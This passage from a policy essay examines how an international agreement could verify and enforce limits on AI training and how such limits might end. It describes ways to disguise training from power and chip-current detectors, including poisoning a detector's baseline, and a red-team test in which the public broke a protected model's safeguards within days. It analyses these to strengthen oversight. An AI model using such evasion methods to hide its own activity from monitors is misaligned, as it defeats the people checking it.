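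### Tracking new chips and gathering them in

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to the declared site where it is installed. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors oversaw its destruction, so nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

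Arms inspectors have done similar work. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the vehicles that left. For AI, the main gap is a chip factory outside the monitoring system. China is building its own chip supply chain, and the draft would stop AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

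Chips that reported their own location would not need to be gathered together, but existing chips lack this feature, and owners could refuse the software update that added it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip-based controls that could withstand a capable state. Until then, they see destroying the chips as the only alternative to monitored sites. Finding the large sites might take days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters could take longer, because someone may first have to build space for them.

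### Telling training from running a model

The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, often on the same chips that could train forbidden ones. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips are doing.

The simplest method is for inspectors to allow only slow connections between chips. With the training methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so slowly connected chips can still answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model. This method needs no new invention, but it would stop working if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts that research.

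Another method is to have the chips record their own work. Baker and colleagues consider this the most informative approach and the hardest to secure. Lone researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

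Sensors outside the chip avoid that problem, and researchers tested several in 2026. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that detects this pattern. Using five-minute samples, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training and falsely flagged 1% of samples that contained no training.

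They then tried eight disguises. The best one, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of the samples, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs. Small experiments also suggested that a developer using this disguise would need 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. These findings are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues had no power data from a real data centre. Their meter can also mistake other work with a similar rhythm for training, which supports the warning in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from jobs such as climate simulation.

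A sensor on each chip gives more detail. In 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI described two ways to use these sensors. Inspectors can train a detector on examples of permitted and forbidden work, or they can record what permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips and treat anything different as suspicious.

Detectors trained on examples work well until someone uses a disguise that wasn't in the training data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a detector on 93 kinds of training, 59 of them disguised. It used readings that chips already produce and was about 98% accurate overall, but it caught only 43% of one disguised form of fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp had a similar problem with a probe that measured electric current, but adding another test raised detection to at least 98%.

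Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded permitted work on a single Nvidia H200. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training, whether or not the training was disguised. It also detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of permitted work, the detector began to miss one kind of hidden training altogether. It still detected undisguised training and raised no alarm on permitted work, so a routine check would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors would have to be certain what the chip was doing while they made the recording.

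Results from one chip running a small model may also not hold for a data centre. If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run involves many chips at once, but nobody has yet shown how well that works.

### Counting the operations

To enforce a cap, inspectors also need to know the size of a training run, which is roughly the number of chips times their working speed times how long they ran. A developer would declare these figures along with its data and code. Inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on computers they trusted and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related check, in which inspectors would keep a short digital fingerprint of everything that entered or left a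 data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprint.

Small errors matter when the cap is low. If inspectors can account for 99% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1% equals the work of 1,000 chips, which could pass the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed MIRI assumes, 2,000 H100s would do about 10^25 FLOP in two months, ten times the cap. Sensors with a modest margin of error may therefore be good enough for a cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP but not for one of 10^24. Inspectors enforcing the lower cap would have to rely more on slow cables and their own presence.

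### Checking a test result

To verify an evaluation, inspectors must establish that the developer handed over the right model, that the testers ran the agreed test, and that the developer later released the same model. The developer wants to keep its model secret, and the testers want to keep their questions secret so that nobody can train the model to pass.

Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing that could satisfy both. Each side supplies its material encrypted, and the chip runs a program both have approved and signs the result. Britain's institute piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. If the two sides don't trust the chip, the testers could supply and guard the computers while the developer controlled what information left the room, perhaps releasing only the word "pass" or "fail".

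Neither arrangement proves that the model tested is the one the company uses. For that, inspectors need a reliable record of how the company trained it, so they can't check evaluations until they can check training. A genuine result can also be a poor measure of danger, because current tests miss things.

### Checking a research ban

Because research leaves few physical traces, inspectors would mostly watch people. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do restricted work, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. An unfamiliar technique in a declared training run would also be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

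Governments could make it easier for AI researchers to comply by paying them to do other work. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not need to sell their skills. AI researchers earn far more, but the number who matter most may be small. Scher and colleagues quote an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to build a frontier model.

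These methods get weaker as AI does more of the research, because a secret project then needs fewer people. The same trend makes a speed limit on self-improving AI very hard to check. A power meter can't distinguish a model designing training experiments from one writing accounting software, because both are finished models answering requests. Inspectors would have to read the requests to tell the difference. AI companies already scan requests for signs of weapons work, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this catches everything, and Wasil and colleagues left the detection of forbidden uses to future research.

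Even with full access, inspectors could not easily tell how much of a company's progress came from AI rather than from its staff or new chips. A waiting period, such as Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, would be easier to verify. If inspectors could trust the company's logs, they would only need to know when training ended and when the company first used the model for research.

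### Reports, informers and inspections

Technical checks have gaps that other sources can partly fill, each with its own way of failing:

| Source | What it can reveal | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' reports | Who rents many chips, and for how long | Developer splits the work or owns its data centres |
| Satellites | Large buildings and waste heat | State builds underground or underwater |
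| Power monitoring | Unusually heavy electricity use | Site passes for a factory or sits inside a power plant |
| Interviews | Contradictions between colleagues | A small group rehearses its story |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, runs and research | Team is small, loyal and closely watched |
| Challenge inspections | What is inside a suspected site | Nobody knows where to look, or the accused state objects |

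Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that sellers of computing power identify their customers, as banks do. A developer could try to evade detection by splitting a model's training among several providers, each of which would see only a modest job. Inspectors could still detect this if every provider could recognise training and reported it. Reports from cloud providers add little when the company that trains the model also owns the chips.

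Whistleblower schemes can begin at once, and they work better against large projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors. If each member of a secret project that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would do so. The chance falls to 39% for a team of 50 and 18% for a team of 20. A government would also lower these chances by choosing people who were less likely to talk. The MIRI draft offers informers asylum and protects their families, but it doesn't offer money, which states might see as bribing their citizens to betray them. American securities regulators do pay informers, and in a 2016 case, three who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million.

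Interviews have a similar weakness. The draft lets a researcher's government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people will disclose a secret state project while an official from that state is listening.

In a challenge inspection, one country demands to see a suspicious site in another. The MIRI draft requires access within 24 hours, during which officials may search departing people and vehicles, and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. In a day, a state could delete a model but could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed. Inspectors might therefore prove that a state had hidden a data centre but be unable to tell what it had been used for, so the agreement should treat the hidden chips as a violation in themselves, as the MIRI draft does.

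### Is a trigger harder to verify than a cap?

A rule that companies test models before release can be easier to verify than a cap on training. A company can show the tests it ran, but proving that nobody has trained a forbidden model means accounting for all the large computing clusters.

A treaty that halts development after a dangerous finding is harder to verify than a cap set at the same size of training run. To know that developers have submitted every large model for testing, inspectors must find every large training run, which requires most of the chip monitoring that a cap does. They must also verify the test. If the result triggers a halt, they must verify the halt too, with equipment already in place, because a government can't spend 120 days looking for chips after the finding. By then the dangerous model also exists, and anyone with a copy could run it on far fewer chips than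 it took to train.

A trigger usually comes with a higher compute threshold, though, and larger training runs are easier to detect. A treaty that required testing for models above 10^26 FLOP could work despite measurement errors that would make a cap of 10^24 FLOP unenforceable. Enforcing a low cap requires a difficult measurement of hardware, while enforcing a trigger requires an easier measurement and a difficult judgement about the model.

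Under a participation condition, an unexplained power reading could also cast doubt on both countries' duties. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, from asking for an explanation to inspecting more closely and temporarily pausing the suspect cluster. These steps would help keep an unproven suspicion from ending the agreement.

### Breakout time

Verification is designed to catch secret violations, but a government could also expel the inspectors and break the limits openly. *Breakout time* is how long that government would then need to develop a dangerous system, and other states would have only that long to respond.

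The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. With AI, the interval could be much shorter. A state that seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the MIRI cap in three hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce a dangerous system, and the state would also need time for data and experiments, but it could start from a powerful model it had kept from before the agreement.

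The MIRI draft's dispute procedure is fast by diplomatic standards, but it could use up six of those 12 days before anyone proposes a penalty. An accused government has five days to explain itself and, if the council then orders an inspection, another day to admit the inspectors.

Breakout is quick because the chips already exist. Scher and colleagues write that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They would still keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that good monitoring and political will can make up for the shorter warning time.

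Less drastic measures could gain time. The draft would allow a limit on yearly chip production, so that no country could build up a reserve. Governments could keep chips in third countries, or fit them with locks that stop them working unless several states regularly renew permission. Locks would lengthen breakout time the most for chips in use. But as Baker and colleagues warn, a rival could use them for coercion, and they would have to withstand a government with physical possession of the chips.

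### Responses to a violation

The mildest legal response is to stop complying as well. Under the Vienna Convention, a party commits a *material breach* when it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other party may then suspend or end its own duties. In a larger treaty, the remaining parties may do so by unanimous agreement. A single state may also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, a rule written with disarmament in mind.

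The prospect of a renewed race may deter cheating, but once a party has cheated, suspension leaves the world with two dangerous projects instead of one. The MIRI draft therefore concentrates on stopping the violator. Its council could impose extra monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware and call for sanctions. Members could also freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.

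Sanctions are slow and have a mixed record. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, and the agreement limiting that programme came nine years later. North Korea also came under UN sanctions in 2006 and continued to build nuclear weapons. Export controls on chips are slow too. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a country cut off from new ones falls steadily behind, but it can still use the chips it has. Both measures could stop a state from building up a programme over several years, but they would not stop a training run that takes 12 days.

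In that case, the draft allows "Protective Actions": cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Governments have used similar measures to stop nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Under the draft, a state that attacked would have to publish its reasons, limit itself to the AI project and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

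### Could enforcement start a war?

Scher and colleagues argue that states would act against a dangerous project whether or not a treaty mentioned it, so it is better to state the threat clearly and limit it. A clear threat may well deter more cheating than a vague one. But the limits in their draft are weak, because the council would review each attack afterwards and the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

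The legal argument is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to a state that suffers an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. Members may arguably have consented in advance, but the draft also allows attacks on countries outside the agreement, which would not have consented.

An unnecessary war would most likely start with a mistake. In the power-meter simulation, the false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1%, so monitoring 1,000 innocent data centres would produce about one false alarm a day. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to an inspection, but disastrous if it leads to an air strike. Better evidence doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, even though UN inspectors had been searching the country until shortly before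 the invasion.

Force is also a more believable threat against some states than others. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so the main deterrents between them would be sabotage, trade restrictions and the prospect of a renewed race. A smaller country would face a real threat of attack from two powers that were themselves largely safe from attack, which gives it a reason to distrust the agreement.

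The danger of war therefore depends partly on how many chips an agreement leaves in use. If a violator needed years to rebuild its hardware, other governments could send inspectors, argue and try sanctions before anyone considered an attack. They would have little time for any of that if the violator needed only 12 days.

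## How limits are loosened, ended or abandoned

A government can get out of a limit on AI without violating it, by persuading the other parties that the danger has passed, waiting for the agreement to expire, or giving notice and leaving. Most proposals barely address any of these routes. Finke, who studied them in detail, notes that some people see the lack of consensus on how limits would end as an obstacle to reaching any agreement.

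### Bans that last until something is shown

Most standing limits have a release condition. The 2025 public statement against superintelligence has two: scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. These are minimum conditions, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met. The statement does not specify who would judge whether they had been met. Polls could measure public support, but the results depend on the question asked. In the campaign's own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A treaty would have to set the poll question in advance or require a vote.

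Scher and colleagues want their limits to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest that governments might lift the limits when:

- researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, have spent years successfully solving its problems;
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
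- strong controls prevent people from misusing or spreading dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power or the balance between states.

The draft's articles on duration and amendment contain none of these conditions. The agreement would have no end date. The parties would review it every three years, and the Executive Council could amend it by consensus. Legally, the United States and China could therefore agree to end the limits at any time, even if nobody had solved alignment. Either country could also keep them in force after every condition had been met.

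Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. One argument for a short pause is that AI could do the alignment research. They answer that early systems may not be able to solve the problem and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They add that people would have to trust the AI doing the work or find a way to get useful work from a system they did not trust.

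### Never, or not yet

Finke cites Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute for the view that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued that nobody could control a superintelligence because it would be too fast and complex for people to follow. He compared a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the rules required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand or direct the business.

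Aguirre would still have objections to superintelligence if alignment were solved, because a system that obeyed one government would threaten every other government, and they might go to war to stop it. On this view, a purely technical condition for lifting limits, such as proof that a system follows orders, would leave a major danger in place.

Aguirre accepts that humanity might eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, but only once it had the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, and only as a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole. Aguirre argues for waiting because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a mistake could be permanent. This is a strong argument for delay, but it leaves open how humanity as a whole would make the decision.

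The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, although a later Congress could repeal it. Finke suggests why such a ban might not need a release condition. A compute cap needs one because compute only roughly indicates danger, so the cap may eventually block safe systems. A ban on a dangerous ability, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help, could stay in force for as long as that ability was dangerous. But nobody yet has a test for such abilities that developers could not evade.

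### How earlier treaties have ended

Finke examined nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found that none defines the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They rely on end dates, rules for leaving, or both:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party gave notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934; the treaty ended in 1936 |
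| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then unlimited from 1995 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Ozone convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
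| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five more | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months | Nobody has left |

These treaties needed a release condition less than an AI agreement would. Their negotiators did not expect research to make nuclear or biological weapons safe, whereas most people who propose limits on AI hope that research will eventually make the limits unnecessary. Negotiators of an AI agreement would therefore have to write a release condition, which none of these treaties contains.

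### Four tests for a release condition

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition is *accurate* if it is met only when the risk has fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. It *preserves sovereignty* if a state that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out. It is *verifiable* if every party can tell whether it has been met and trusts the evidence. It has *precedent* if earlier treaties used it successfully.

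Finke ranks the criteria in that order on the assumption that the governments signing an agreement fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments with that much fear will accept inspections and give up some freedom. Finke also assumes that they expect large economic gains from AI, which makes accuracy more important because an unnecessary limit would cost them those gains.

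President Trump, who told the UN that the United States meant to win the race to superintelligence, does not fit these assumptions. Finke answers that governments would not negotiate limits at all unless they shared the fear. That is reasonable when a limit is signed, but if the limit lasts for years, an election could bring in a government that cares less about the risk and would probably put sovereignty first.

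Finke grades seven options:

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
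| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Some of these grades look generous. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy but warns that a period without incidents under the limits would reveal little about more powerful systems. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Governments would have to decide how many incidents were acceptable, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. It can also be hard to tell whether the AI, its user or its maker was responsible, which casts doubt on the high grade for verifiability.

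A global project would end the race between companies, but its existence would not show that its work was safe. Tying the end of the limits to such a project could also give one country a veto. For example, if the limits could end only once China joined, China could keep them in force by staying out.

Progress in preparedness is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. It covers safety research as well as society's ability to withstand cyberattacks, job losses and other shocks. Finke suggests that governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the limits. They could also give the council a list of technical problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The list might include proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or fully explaining a powerful model's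 outputs in terms of concepts that people understand. Finke also suggests that each government could submit a plan for coping with advanced AI. None of these would be enough alone, and Finke does not recommend a particular one.

### Meeting the letter of a condition

Companies that stand to make a fortune when a limit ends will work hard to satisfy its release condition, whether or not their systems become safer. Finke describes a test of a defence against misuse that shows how a system could meet such a condition and still be unsafe. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions. They often got harmful answers, but nobody found a method that worked on all ten. The developers then opened a challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found one.

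A release condition that required 3,000 hours without a complete success would therefore have been met by a system that the public could defeat in days. Simple statistics show how little such a test can establish. If every hour of testing has the same chance of success, 3,000 hours without one show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1,000 hours:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001

If attackers succeed in misusing a model up to once per 1,000 hours of trying, a million hours of attempts could produce up to 1,000 successes. To show that the rate was below one in a million hours, testers would need about three million hours without a success, or roughly 1,500 people working full time for a year. The testers would also have to be as inventive as the attackers.

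On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explained in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the score is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much better at solving problems.

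OpenAI did not specify the first threshold, who would set the limits, or how they would be enforced. In a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI also wants developers to show that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. But without a numerical limit or someone to judge compliance, nobody could show that a company had gone too far.

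Negotiators could make a condition harder to game by keeping some tests secret, changing them regularly and requiring several kinds of evidence. Each of these measures gives the judges more discretion, so states would have to trust the judges.

### When states reject the experts

Finke expects governments to disagree with an expert council. They may weigh dangers differently, with one government most worried about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. They may also accept more or less risk than the council does. If the council's decision were final, some governments would see that as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to sign.

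The experts may not agree among themselves either. Finke thinks a survey of American and Chinese specialists would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though it might reveal some unexpected agreement. A minority's doubts could keep a limit in place for years if lifting it required consensus. If a simple majority were enough, governments might lift the limit while many experts still expected a disaster.

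A council could instead publish its findings and leave the decision to governments. They would keep their sovereignty, but they could ignore a warning or reject an assurance that AI was safe. Negotiators could make warnings harder to ignore by allowing governments to loosen the limit only after a favourable finding, without obliging them to do so. The council's experts could then block premature loosening, but the limit might last longer than necessary, which is a serious disadvantage for anyone who expects AI to bring large benefits soon.

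### Five years, then new conditions

Finke would put the limits in place first and write the release condition later, because nobody can yet write a good one. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to follow the example of the 1985 ozone convention, which started with research and left restrictions to a later protocol.

The agreement would last five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose release conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

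This plan gives researchers time to see how the limits affect safety work before anyone decides when to lift them. Its weakness is that the agreement lapses unless the parties decide to extend it, so a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the limits stay in force if the parties disagree. Finke suggests that the approval of a designated group of states could be enough, but this would help only if the reluctant government was not in that group.

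The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a safer default. It required its parties to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, without the option of letting it lapse. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could similarly continue for two more years at a time until the parties approved release conditions. A government that could not accept this could still withdraw, but only openly and with stated reasons.

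New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows the risk of an end date. The two countries extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. When the extension ran out in 2026, they had no treaty to replace it.

### The day a limit expires

Developers who expected an agreement to end would prepare for that day. They could buy chips, collect data and design large training runs without breaking a compute cap. Finke warns that negotiators might have to restrict this preparation too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies would also know exactly when to lobby governments against renewal.

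Suppose the cap was 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, within 12 days of the expiry a company with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 100 times as large, and one with a million H100s could complete a run 1,000 times as large. If the company had also kept secret a new method as valuable as the transformer, that would multiply its effective compute by about seven. Its first model after the expiry would then be equivalent to one trained with 700 to 7,000 times the old limit, and nobody would have tested any models in between.

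Finke prefers to raise the cap in steps, which would make the change much less abrupt. If the cap tripled every six months, it would take a little over two years to rise a hundredfold. Testers could examine the models at each step, and governments could stop the increases if they found a danger. Limits on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, would also reduce the stockpile. But a gradual increase requires the agreement to remain in force, so the limits could not all expire on a single date.

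### Leaving early

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The MIRI draft copies this clause. The withdrawing state must explain its decision, but other states have little power to prevent the withdrawal because the state makes that judgement itself. The United States used a similar clause in 2001 when it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying it needed better defences against terrorists and hostile states.

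North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 but suspended it a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that only one day of its notice period remained. Many states rejected this claim, and according to Finke the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The dispute gave other governments grounds to say North Korea was still bound by the treaty, but it did not stop the nuclear programme, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006.

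Negotiators could leave out the withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would then determine whether a state could leave:

- Article 54 lets a state withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A state may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so.
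- Article 62 lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform.

The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. North Korea tested the rule on treaties without an exit clause in 1997, when it tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The UN secretary-general replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed, and the UN still counts it as a party.

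Finke thinks a state might rely on Article 62 if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had, but that argument would probably fail. Negotiators are already discussing this possibility, so a state could hardly claim that nobody foresaw it. The members' duty not to exceed the cap would also be unchanged, even though obeying it had become more dangerous. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which wanted to end a treaty on building dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to new environmental knowledge, among other changes, and the court held that such developments were not completely unforeseen. A government that wants to be able to leave when an outsider catches up should have that right written into the agreement.

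Finke recommends a withdrawal clause mainly because of this outsider. If there were no such outsider, Finke would leave the clause out, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave before the end of 1936. Finke bases the proposed four-month notice period on a scenario in which the outsider has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when they saw construction begin could be free of the limit by the time the data centre opened. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

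The calculation allows no time for late detection. If members noticed the construction two months late, the outsider could exceed the limit for two months before they were free to respond. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and a slower project would give members more time. Reliable chip monitoring would also give earlier warning, which Finke accepts could justify a different period.

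Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to use that time to hand over or disable, under inspection, all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The state would then be released from the agreement but would have no practical freedom to develop advanced AI, because it would have lost this hardware and could still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

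A government determined to race would be unlikely to surrender its chips before leaving. It could give notice, keep the hardware and finish a large training run long before the year was up. The length of the notice period would then matter little unless other states already had some control over the chips, such as locks that needed their regular approval. Finke assumes they would have no such control. If so, a short notice period may work better, because a government that can leave lawfully in four months has less reason to break the agreement.
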